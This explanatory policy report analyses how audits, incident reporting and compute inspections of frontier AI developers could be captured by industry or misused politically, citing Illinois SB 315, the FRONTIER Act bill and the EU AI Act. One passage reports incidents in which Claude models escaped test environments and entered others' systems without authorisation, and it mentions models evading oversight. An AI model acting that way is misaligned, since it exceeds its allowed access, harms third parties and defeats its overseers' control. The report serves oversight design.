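# Capture and misuse of audits, incident reporting and compute inspections for AI developers

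## What audits, incident reports and compute inspections are, and how they can be misused

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify them by their revenue and the amount of computation used in training. Governments, researchers and some of the companies have proposed three ways for outsiders to check on them: independent audits, compulsory reports of serious incidents, and inspections of the chips and data centres (compute) on which the models run. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for such oversight, arguing that self-regulation would probably fall short and that governments would need safety standards, information about what developers were doing and some power to enforce compliance.

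An inspector powerful enough to find what a company hides is also powerful enough to harm it. The inspector has to see secrets, question staff and be able to attach consequences to a bad finding. An inspector could also use these powers to pass secrets to a rival, halt a product on a pretext, or intimidate a company whose executives have criticised the government. Yet an inspector who depends on the company for access and fees may find nothing. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and that ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Guarding against one of these failures can make the other more likely. For example, keeping findings strictly secret protects a developer from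 leaks but also shields a lenient auditor from criticism.

### The three instruments

In an audit, someone other than the developer's management checks whether the developer's systems and practices meet a stated standard or whether its claims are true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into verification, which confirms specific claims, such as how much compute a training run used, and evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a model or the company operating it. It recommends that private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, do most of this work, with governments setting minimum requirements and supervising the auditors. Public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have already tested some models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed.

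How much an auditor sees varies widely. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they regard as the peak of current practice, the auditor spends a limited time on a particular system and relies heavily on what the company provides. At higher levels the auditor also examines model internals, training processes and governance records and interviews staff, and at the highest the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now. Developers currently grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Several of Brundage's co-authors work at organisations that test frontier models, including METR and Apollo Research. They know these contracts at first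 hand and also have a stake in the demand for audits.

A bad audit finding puts pressure on a developer only if a law requires action, customers decline to buy or an insurer raises the premium. Under the Brundage proposal, the full report goes to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to a regulator, while the public may get a summary or a redacted version. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed a White House accord that commits developers to external audits. Under the accord, a damning report would go to a committee of the company's own board. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies later agreed to hire an auditor by the end of December. But National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the document names no auditors, sets no detailed test standards, imposes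 no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge.

An incident report is a notice to an authority or the public that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, serious harm or escaped its limits. The developer is usually the main source of the evidence against itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists recent examples. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other parties' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar testing incidents.

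In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) describes a possible fuller reporting system. Company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would send structured reports to a government coordinator, who would rank them by severity and pass them to specialist working groups. The reports would cover dangerous capabilities, such as those in cyberattack or biology, signs that a model was evading oversight, security breaches such as the theft of a model, and hidden flaws in a model's training. They would include transcripts and details of the developer's security controls. The working groups could have an AI system isolated from the network, revoke access to it, or take an extreme case to the National Security Council. For the United States, Mehta suggests the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and CAISI as coordinators, but concedes that neither has a mandate to compel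 such reports.

Candour makes an incident report useful to people trying to contain the damage, but equally useful to a prosecutor, a competitor or an official looking for leverage. A developer who expects a report to be used against it has a reason to report less.

Compute inspection means checking, on site or through monitoring devices, where AI chips are and what their owners use them for. An authority can in principle trace the leading chips because only a handful of companies design them and even fewer can manufacture them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on operations that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. These operations need large sites, which satellites can photograph, and draw enough electricity for power meters to help estimate how much computation is going on. Inspectors have to establish that the operator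 has described the chips' uses accurately and that no undeclared use is under way, either in a known data centre or in a hidden one. Baker and colleagues describe methods ranging from security features inside chips to interviews with staff, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the devices.

Inspectors must not carry away the model itself. A model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, fit in computer files, and a thief who copies those files gets the product of the whole training run without paying for it. Training data, code and methods can also save a rival years of costly trial and error. Baker and colleagues treat protection of models, data and code as a condition of any workable inspection. They also warn that verification without restraint could centralise information and power. Some monitoring mechanisms can be used for enforcement, so the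 person who can check a data centre may also be able to shut it down. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such step.

Even a refusal to cooperate is hard to interpret. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors in nuclear non-proliferation can presume that an uncooperative party has broken the rules. That presumption makes sense against a cheating state, but it could turn a company's reasonable objection to an inspector copying its trade secrets into an offence.

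### Industry capture

Industry capture is the bending of an oversight regime to serve the regulated companies at the public's expense. Its best-known theorist is the economist George Stigler, who in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". (He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, observe.)

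Stigler starts from the state's power to coerce, which private firms lack. An industry can seek four things from that power: direct subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, help against substitute products (or for complementary ones), and price-fixing. Industries usually prefer control over entry to money. When Stigler wrote, American oil import quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year, but he estimated that the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. He argued that refiners preferred quotas because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer it attracted.

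He tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing traffic to the roads. If regulation followed economic interests, limits should have been looser where farmers owned many trucks, where rail hauls were long (trucks competed poorly over long distances) and where good roads made the public worry less about damage. All three relationships were in the predicted direction. Together they accounted for about half the variation among states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

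An audit that costs every AI developer the same amount is the smallest burden for the largest developers, and requiring a licence to train models directly controls who can enter the market. Anderljung and colleagues discussed licensing as an option in 2023. Two of the paper's six lead authors worked at OpenAI, and others on the paper worked at Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which would make a follower of Stigler suspicious.

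Stigler and his later critics disagree mainly about whether suspicion is enough to establish capture. Stigler held that a law's true purpose should be deduced from its actual effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reply that this makes capture far too easy to find. Almost any regulation redistributes income, so a researcher who looks for winners will find some. They argue that a claim of capture must pass three tests: it must offer an account of the public interest that others could disprove, show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. By this standard, the authorship of the 2023 paper proves very little, because it shows that industry took part in a proposal but not that policy changed or that the public was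 harmed.

Carpenter and Moss admit that requiring proof of intent may lead researchers to miss real cases. This is a bigger problem for someone designing a regime than for a historian, because a designer has good reason to close off an opportunity for capture before anyone can prove that a company has used it.

Moss and Carpenter's distinction between strong and weak capture helps decide whether to repair a captured regulation or to abolish or replace it. In their concluding chapter, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, a regulation with benefits B and costs K is worth having if B − K is at least some minimum η. Capture subtracts a further amount C. It is strong if B − K − C falls below η, and weak if the regulation is still worth having. Suppose that audits bring benefits worth 10, cost 4 and must yield a net benefit of at least 1. They would still be worth having if capture subtracted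 up to 5. Lenient audits that still catch some dangerous faults would be a case for repair. Audits that falsely reassured the public, and left it worse off than no audits would, would be a case for abolition or a fresh start. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. They also think that companies now press more often to weaken rules than to raise barriers against rivals, so capture of an AI regime might well take the form of missing rules and unused powers.

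In cultural capture, a term Moss and Carpenter take from the legal scholar James Kwak, officials absorb the industry's view of the world until they sincerely believe that its agenda serves the public. It requires no bribes or promises of jobs, and it can happen wherever regulators learn about the technology from the companies they regulate. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names fast innovation, the industry's advantage in information and concentrated resources as conditions that favour capture, and finds all of them in AI. These conditions are reasons to expect capture, but they are not evidence that it has happened. Moss and Carpenter also cite work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty showing that in complex fields, a regulator who relies on companies for information may look captured even while doing the best that anyone could for the public.

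### Political capture and pretext

Stigler also saw the reverse danger, that an industry may be "singled out by the state to be used for alien purposes", although his successors have paid it less attention. Political capture occurs when people in government use an oversight regime to serve aims outside its legal purpose.

The closest treatment in administrative law is *Executive Capture of Agency Decisionmaking* (Whelan, 2022), which uses the term "internal agency capture" for interference by a president or White House officials in an agency's scientific judgments. Its main case is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which the first Trump administration pressed to authorise unproven COVID-19 treatments. Whelan accepts that presidents may influence agencies, which are already part of the executive, and that their involvement can serve the public, so she does not treat all presidential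 influence as capture. She objects to interference with scientific findings, especially when it is covert, because officials who present a policy choice as a scientific result avoid the scrutiny that an open order would receive.

The distinction is useful for AI because an official might want an evaluator to find a model dangerous, or safe, for reasons unrelated to the tests. Political influence on enforcement is not always an abuse, however. Moss and Carpenter report a study of mine safety in which changes of political leadership affected enforcement beyond any industry influence, and voters may reasonably expect a new government to enforce some laws more strictly. The two kinds of capture can also favor the same outcome. Whelan describes a knee implant that the FDA cleared against the conclusion of its own scientific reviewers, amid reports of persistent pressure from New Jersey congressmen.

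A pretext is a stated reason for official action that is not the real or predominant one. The stated reason can still be true. For example, a developer may have broken a reporting rule, but an official may be pursuing it mainly because its chief executive donated to an opposing party. An official who sincerely overestimates a risk is making an error, not using a pretext. As with industry capture, intent is hard to prove, because harm to a critic of the government does not establish that officials intended it. Carpenter and Moss's tests for industry capture carry over reasonably well if the statute's purpose replaces the public interest and the official's conduct replaces the industry's.

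The choice of auditors already shows how hard it can be to tell legitimate vetting from misuse. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that administration officials distrusted the groups best placed to review frontier models because of their ideological leanings, in particular their ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose supporters favour slowing AI development. Officials can reasonably ask about an auditor's prior commitments. Excluding every auditor who thinks AI is dangerous would be misuse, but officials could justify it in the same words.

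### Four questions about legitimacy

A regime is legitimate when the public and those subject to it have good reason to accept its decisions. Legitimacy doesn't depend on whether they actually accept them, since people can resent a fair inspection or approve of an unfair one. Readers can assess a regime's legitimacy by asking four questions.

An authority uses a power lawfully only if a statute gives it that power for that purpose. Mehta believes CAISI has no mandate to compel incident reports. If so, a demand by CAISI for compulsory reports would fail this test.

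To be impartial, the decision-maker needs to be independent of both the companies and politicians. AEI's *Responding to the erosion of independent regulation* describes independence as a set of features, such as fixed terms, limits on removal and appeal to courts, and adds that no agency has all of them, so impartiality will be a matter of degree.

For the procedure to be fair, the developer should know the case against it and be able to answer. Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors in an audit, while barring them from unduly influencing its conclusions.

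An oversight regime can be lawful, impartial and fair and still fail to reduce the risk that justified it. Baker and colleagues point out that an inspector could confirm that a developer trained a model below some compute limit without knowing whether the limit addresses the danger.

A pretextual inquiry may rest on a valid statute and follow the prescribed steps, and fail only on impartiality. A designer therefore has to ask all four questions about each stage of a regime, because each stage can fail in favour of the industry or the government.

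| Stage | How it fails in the industry's favour | How it fails through political misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Large developers secure standards that they already meet or that smaller rivals cannot afford | Officials write vague duties and later read them against a company they dislike |
| Auditor | The developer picks and pays an auditor who wants the next contract | Officials exclude auditors for their opinions or steer the work to allies |
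| Public body | Staff adopt the industry's outlook or hope for jobs in it | Political leaders overrule technical findings or dismiss the people who made them |
| Inspection | The developer controls what inspectors see, and when | Inspectors gather unrelated secrets, or officials use control over chips as a threat |
| Reports | Developers leave incidents out or describe grave ones as minor | Officials leak candid reports or use them in unrelated cases |
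| Sanctions | Violations bring no penalty, or one too small to matter | A small breach brings a shutdown or a forced change of control |

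## Writing the rules: which laws require audits and how industry influences them

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require frontier developers to hire outside auditors. California and New York require large developers to publish safety plans, and the European Union lets its own officials test models. A federal audit bill was still before Congress in December 2026. Developers have backed some American bills and sought changes to others.

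### Laws, bills and promises

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on July 6 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its audit requirement applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in one incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. From January 1, 2028, each company must also hire a third party every year to check that it has complied with the framework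 and with related duties to publish and report.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) traces the core obligations of Illinois's law to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The audit requirement is Illinois's main addition. The law firm Akerman notes that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own plan.

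The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns checking to a public authority, the European Commission, which has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, so it need not rely on an auditor hired by the developer. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold.

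In the United States, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill on July 23, 2026, the date given in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has three tiers:

- Any company that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model and notify the government of serious incidents.
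- A "large" developer would also need a published framework and a yearly compliance audit. To count as large, a company must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years.
- A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body with a government licence, to judge whether its precautions are adequate.

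The FRONTIER Act turns one part of an earlier discussion draft into legislative text, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Under that draft, *The Great American AI Act* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) would both audit compliance and assess adequacy. The new bill separates the two jobs and does not require the compliance auditor to have a licence.

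In California, two bills proposed in 2025 would let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models (SB 813) and require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency (AB 1405). The White House accord of September 29, 2026, is a promise by its signatories and is not legally binding.

| Regime and status | Who is covered | Who checks | Who selects and pays | Compulsory access | What is published | What a bad finding triggers |
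|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (law; Commission enforcement since August 2026) | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for systemic risk | The Commission or experts it appoints | The Commission selects | The model, through software interfaces or other technical means, including source code | No general duty to publish the evaluation | Orders to reduce risks or to restrict or withdraw the model; fines for violations of up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
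| Illinois SB 315 (law; audits from 2028) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | A third party, every year | The developer does both | Materials the auditor reasonably needs | A summary and a redacted report | Publication; possible civil penalties if the finding shows a violation |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act (laws) | Large frontier developers | No compulsory auditor | Not applicable | None for an auditor | The developer's safety framework | Not applicable |
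| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | Large developers | A third party, every year | The developer does both | Materials, records, staff and systems | A summary and a redacted report | Publication; up to $1 million a day if the developer broke its framework |
| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment (bill) | Very large developers | A licensed IVO, at least every six months | The developer hires from licensed bodies | Unredacted materials, records, staff and systems | A summary and a redacted report | A written response by the developer; referral for an emergency order if catastrophe is imminent |
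| White House accord (promise) | Companies that signed | An external auditor | The company hires | None enforceable in law | No legal duty | A report to a committee of the company's board |

Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both have developers write their own frameworks. Suppose a framework promises that the company will test every new model for its ability to help someone build a biological weapon. If staff skip the test, an auditor can report a violation. But if they run a test so easy that any model would pass, an auditor who checks only compliance may have nothing to report. To address this, the FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment, and the IVO would examine whether a very large developer's precautions were good enough.

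The bill, however, treats precautions as good enough if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. If this means comparing expected values, a model with $200 billion in expected benefits would pass despite a 1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster, because the expected harm is $100 billion. It would pass even if the developer could halve the danger for a trivial sum. An assessor could reasonably demand that precaution anyway, but the definition does not clearly require it.

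The bill also treats broken promises more strictly than inadequate precautions. A large developer must comply with its own framework, so breaking a promise in it would be a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each day. If an IVO finds a very large developer's precautions inadequate, the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations. The bill sets penalties for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access, missing required reports or misrepresenting facts in them. It sets no penalty for leaving a reported weakness unrepaired, although the department could write rules requiring repairs. A company that promises little is therefore less likely to be penalized after a compliance audit, which makes the government's minimum requirements especially important.

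Officials may not see the full audit report. Under the Illinois law, the developer sends the state a redacted copy and may make the same kinds of redactions when it answers a later request from the state. The FRONTIER Act is inconsistent. One clause gives the Commerce Department a redacted copy of the compliance audit, but another requires developers to send the department an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions. The bill is clearer that IVO assessments go to the department and the developer at the same time and that officials may examine them in full.

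### What policy experts said about industry influence

Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study of how companies influence American AI policy. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staff member, researchers, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with experts from Europe and Britain. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. In interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, they asked about the goals of regulation and of industry, showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence, and asked which mattered most in AI policy. Two team members independently coded the transcripts.

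| Channel | What it involves | Interviews naming it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding, jobs and access to computing | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing favourable ones | 9 |
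| Status | Benefiting from deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing coverage through sponsorship, events and relationships | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Giving money, hospitality or prestige | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

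These figures show how widely experts recognised each channel. They do not measure how much any channel changed policy, and showing people a list may prompt them to mention items they would otherwise have left out. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was not random and that influence may change as laws take effect. Most of their interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured, though many were uneasy about how much influence companies had.

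Most interviewees feared that industry would obtain weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition. One of them doubted that companies were trying to build barriers against rivals, because they had not yet turned their products into successful businesses. That reason now looks weak, since a 2026 bill has a separate tier for AI developers earning over $5 billion, which presupposes that some have succeeded. Another thought that worrying about regulatory barriers made little sense when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. This argument remains more convincing, because an audit fee is small compared with that cost.

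Some interviewees feared that voluntary company policies, such as Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, would determine what regulation looked like. One former congressional staff member suggested that a large company might want its existing practices written into law, because it could then avoid new costs while competitors had to match them. The state laws that followed require developers to publish frameworks of a kind that leading companies had already adopted, and the Illinois law also requires them to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices".

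It is fair to conclude that industry influenced the form of these laws, but this does not show whether it weakened them. Legislators may have started from company frameworks because they were the only working examples, and Illinois added a duty to comply, a yearly outside audit and penalties, all of which a voluntary policy lacks. A framework law looks more like capture if it lets companies define adequate safety for themselves indefinitely.

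### What the companies supported

Developers took sharply different positions on two rival Illinois bills in early 2026. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would protect a developer from lawsuits over catastrophic harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). A developer that had been merely careless could therefore avoid a claim by publishing those reports. Fortune (2026) reports that experts considered the bill markedly weak on corporate liability and unlikely to pass.

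Anthropic supported a different bill, SB 3261. According to Fortune, that bill would require developers to publish a safety and child protection plan, create an incident reporting system and make developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Anthropic is harder to accuse of seeking protection when it supports a bill that would expose it to lawsuits, but the bill could hurt its competitors more. Determining whether it would requires comparing how widely children use each company's products and what safeguards each company already has.

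SB 315 is more instructive because it became law. The X Radio reports that amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, an organisation called Secure AI, Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency. They clarified who could act as an auditor, what the audit had to include and how to protect proprietary information. Legislators also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 and specified that private citizens could not sue under the act. The law takes effect in 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the framework and audit duties do not start until 2028.

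Some of these changes clearly benefit developers. The final text lets a developer restrict an auditor's note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. These restrictions can prevent leaks of confidential information about a model, but an auditor who cannot keep notes may struggle to defend a critical finding months later. The delay gave companies another year without audits, but also gave the state agency and a small auditing profession time to prepare. Clearer qualifications for auditors should improve the audits. The X Radio account does not link Anthropic, or any of the other three parties, to a particular change, so it does not show that Anthropic obtained a concession at the public's expense.

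The legislative record doesn't settle the matter either. LegiScan lists four Senate amendments filed between May 11 and May 21, 2026, and names the senator who filed them but not the people who asked for them. The Senate adopted the fourth amendment and passed the bill on the same day the amendment was filed, and the House approved the bill six days later. Anyone outside the negotiations had little time to notice a damaging clause, let alone find out where it came from.

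Wording from one legislature's bill can also end up in another's. The compliance audit provisions in the FRONTIER Act, introduced two months after Illinois passed SB 315, match the Illinois text almost word for word, including the auditor's qualifications and the developer's power to restrict notes. A company that wins a change in one state may therefore affect a national bill without lobbying again. The resemblance could equally be innocent, since drafters routinely reuse clauses that have already survived negotiation.

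### Who falls below the thresholds

Thresholds decide who pays for regulation and which dangerous models escape it. The Illinois test looks at revenue. The FRONTIER Act looks at both revenue and spending, and a company must exceed both limits. Three imaginary companies, each of which has trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, show the difference:

| Company | Revenue | AI development spending over three years | Illinois audit? | FRONTIER Act audit? |
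|---|---|---|---|---|
| A research start-up | $20 million over three years | $3 billion | No | No |
| A growing developer | $200 million over three years | $3 billion | No | Yes |
| An established company entering AI | $1 billion last year | $600 million | Yes | No |

The research start-up is the troubling case because it is exempt from the audit requirement even though its model could be as dangerous as anyone's. It is exempt because it has sold very little, but a company that has spent $3 billion can afford an audit. While revenue is a reasonable measure of a company's ability to pay, it is a poor guide to what its model can do.

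The FRONTIER Act also lets the Commerce Department raise its thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. The department must review them at least every two years to decide whether to raise them. Raising them would make sense if ordinary companies came to train large but harmless models. But developers are learning to get more capability from the same amount of compute. If a model trained below 10²⁶ operations became capable of catastrophic harm, only Congress could extend the law to it.

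Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to raise compute thresholds in the EU AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. The one-way rule in the FRONTIER Act would serve the same interest, but the bill and its sponsors' summary don't show who proposed it. The rule also would not clearly help the largest developers, since they would remain covered after most increases while smaller rivals became exempt.

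### Pre-emption

A federal law pre-empts state law when it prevents states from making or enforcing their own rules on the same subject. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, which makes clear that the bill is meant to pre-empt existing laws too, despite the word "new".

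Companies have an understandable reason to want one national rule, because complying with fifty would waste money that could go to safety. The strength of this reason depends on how much the state laws differ, and lawyers who advise on them disagree about this. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws substantially harmonised and thinks they have together become a de facto national standard. If Davis Wright Tremaine is right, pre-emption would save developers little now and would mainly stop a fourth state from demanding more.

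Pre-emption would strengthen some protections. The federal FRONTIER Act gives compliance auditors access to staff and systems, while the Illinois law mentions only materials. The federal bill also covers more incidents. In Illinois, theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, a condition that the federal bill omits. An escaped model that broke into other companies' computers without hurting anyone could fall outside those parts of the Illinois definition.

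The federal bill is weaker in other respects. Its compliance audit covers only the developer's framework, while the Illinois audit also covers related duties such as publishing accurate reports about new models. Illinois prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk in any setting, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The FRONTIER Act has no such general rule, but it penalises knowing falsehoods in reports on new models, false information in a large developer's registration statement, and material misrepresentations or omissions in the report that a very large developer submits after an IVO assessment.

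Read literally, the bill could also suspend state rules before the federal ones begin. It sets no delayed start date for pre-emption, but developers would have a year after enactment to publish frameworks and arrange their first compliance audits. A clause keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement took effect would close this gap and add almost no burden for a company that wanted a single standard.

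By November 2026, Trahan was reworking the bill to pre-empt only state laws less stringent than the federal one, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would also add audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. That month, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counted 11 co-sponsors for the bill, but warned that a Democratic Congress and a Republican White House made the fate of any AI legislation uncertain.

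A federal minimum would let states set stricter rules, so companies could still face different requirements in different states. A federal maximum would make the rules uniform, but a weak national rule would be difficult to correct. A company's claim to want uniformity is credible if it supports a maximum only when the federal rules are at least as strict as the state rules, but if it supports a maximum regardless of content, it probably wants less regulation.

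### Do audit laws protect incumbents, or are they too weak to bind them?

The argument that audit laws protect incumbents rests on fixed costs. An audit that costs $5 million a year regardless of a company's size would take 1% of revenue from a developer earning $500 million and 0.025% from one earning $20 billion. Spending on lawyers, security staff and engineers' time answering auditors' questions would widen the gap. The larger company might therefore welcome an audit law even if it disliked being audited.

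The thresholds address most of this argument, because a start-up pays nothing for a compulsory audit until it crosses them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company would have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years before it had to hire a compliance auditor, so three audits at $5 million each would cost no more than 1.5% of that spending. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, fellow sponsor Representative Scott Franklin makes the same general point, saying that tying coverage to large investments in AI leaves smaller innovators alone.

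Two versions of the objection remain plausible. First, a growing company's costs jump when it crosses a threshold, which could encourage it to sell itself to a larger one. Second, if only a few auditors are qualified, the biggest developers might book them first and leave newcomers waiting. Neither effect has appeared yet, because no American developer has had to obtain an audit under these laws. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report every year on whether there were enough IVOs to meet demand, but it would not require a similar report on ordinary compliance auditors.

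The text of the laws better supports the charge that they are too weak. The developer writes the framework, chooses the auditor, pays the fee, sets limits on note-taking and redacts the public report. Civil penalties in Illinois reach $3 million per violation, according to The X Radio. That is 0.6% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that must obtain an audit. A company could rationally pay that much to avoid delaying an important product, though the embarrassment of a published violation might do it more harm.

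The federal bill is tougher, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. A violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, which is more than a fifth of a year's revenue for a developer that had just crossed the "very large" threshold, at about $1.67 billion in average yearly revenue. Penalties of this size could hurt large companies, provided that someone detects the violation and a prosecutor brings the case.

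A law can be too weak and still harm competition. If it required only what the largest developers already do, they would change nothing while newcomers spent money to catch up. The public would gain from safer newcomers but learn nothing about whether the largest developers were safe. The current American texts pose less of this risk than universal licensing would, because they exempt most newcomers. On the available evidence, weak rules are a more serious worry than harm to competition. Most of Wei's interviewees shared this worry in 2024, and Moss and Carpenter think companies now press more often to weaken rules than to exclude rivals.

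### What would prove capture

A company may support a bill for innocent reasons. Its managers may believe the technology is dangerous, want customers and investors to trust the company, or fear a stricter law. They may also be tired of taking precautions that a competitor skips, in which case a rule that binds both companies benefits the public as well as the company that asked for it. One of Wei's interviewees thought some companies sincerely supported protections for public health and safety, while another warned that people with narrower aims could co-opt even sincere positions.

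Opposing an audit law doesn't prove a company's integrity either, since the company may be protecting its customers' privacy or avoiding scrutiny of itself. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private. A researcher who relied on press releases would therefore misread both supporters and opponents.

Carpenter and Moss's tests for capture are easier to apply to a single provision than to a whole law, because earlier drafts show the alternative. To count as capture, the provision should serve the company that sought it and weaken protection. Internal documents could establish what the company intended, and drafts and legislators' correspondence could show whether its request affected the provision.

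SB 3444 comes closest to capture in its content, because it would have protected its backer from some lawsuits and taken a remedy away from people harmed by a careless developer. But an attempt to influence policy becomes capture only when policy changes, and the audit law that Illinois enacted in July was a different bill. The confidentiality rules in SB 315 did become law, and the amendments addressed the concerns of a developer, among others, but the public record does not show who wanted the rules or whether they will weaken audits. The one-way thresholds in the FRONTIER Act could weaken protection in future, but the bill has not passed and nobody in industry is known to have written them.

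The Great American AI Act draft required compliance auditors to be licensed, but the FRONTIER Act does not. This change should also be interpreted cautiously. Removing the requirement could let developers hire less demanding auditors, but it could also prevent a shortage by allowing competent firms to work before the government has set up a licensing system. A record of who asked for the change, and why, would help to choose between these explanations.

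### Drafting choices that lower the risk

Legislators could start by publishing a record of each organisation that proposed or commented on a clause, the words it suggested, and the version in which those words appeared. For SB 315, this record would have shown whether Anthropic, the emergency agency or someone else asked for the delay. Publishing the record before the final vote matters more than making it thorough years later. An amendment introduced on the day of the vote should have its own entry.

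Disclosure alone won't do much. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency requirements would be enough to restrain industry, and one thought that disclosing lobbyists' meetings would be only slightly effective. A company can shape a bill by supplying the ideas everyone else starts from, long before there is a clause to attribute to the company. Honest legislators may also hesitate to seek expert advice if every exploratory conversation becomes public. Recording proposals for statutory language, but leaving general discussion informal, would make them less hesitant.

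Funding for public-interest participants addresses the imbalance more directly. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry employed 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI issues in Washington in 2023. The FRONTIER Act would open its regulations to public comment, but that does little for a group that cannot afford an engineer to read a technical proposal. Grants could pay for independent specialists, and an appointed public advocate could argue for people who have no organisation of their own. Developers should not be able to reduce the funding, and officials should not be able to withhold it from critics. Funding should begin before a law is formally proposed. One of Wei's European interviewees considered that stage the most important because it is when people decide what the law will look like. Wider consultation takes time, which is a drawback when the technology changes every few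 months.

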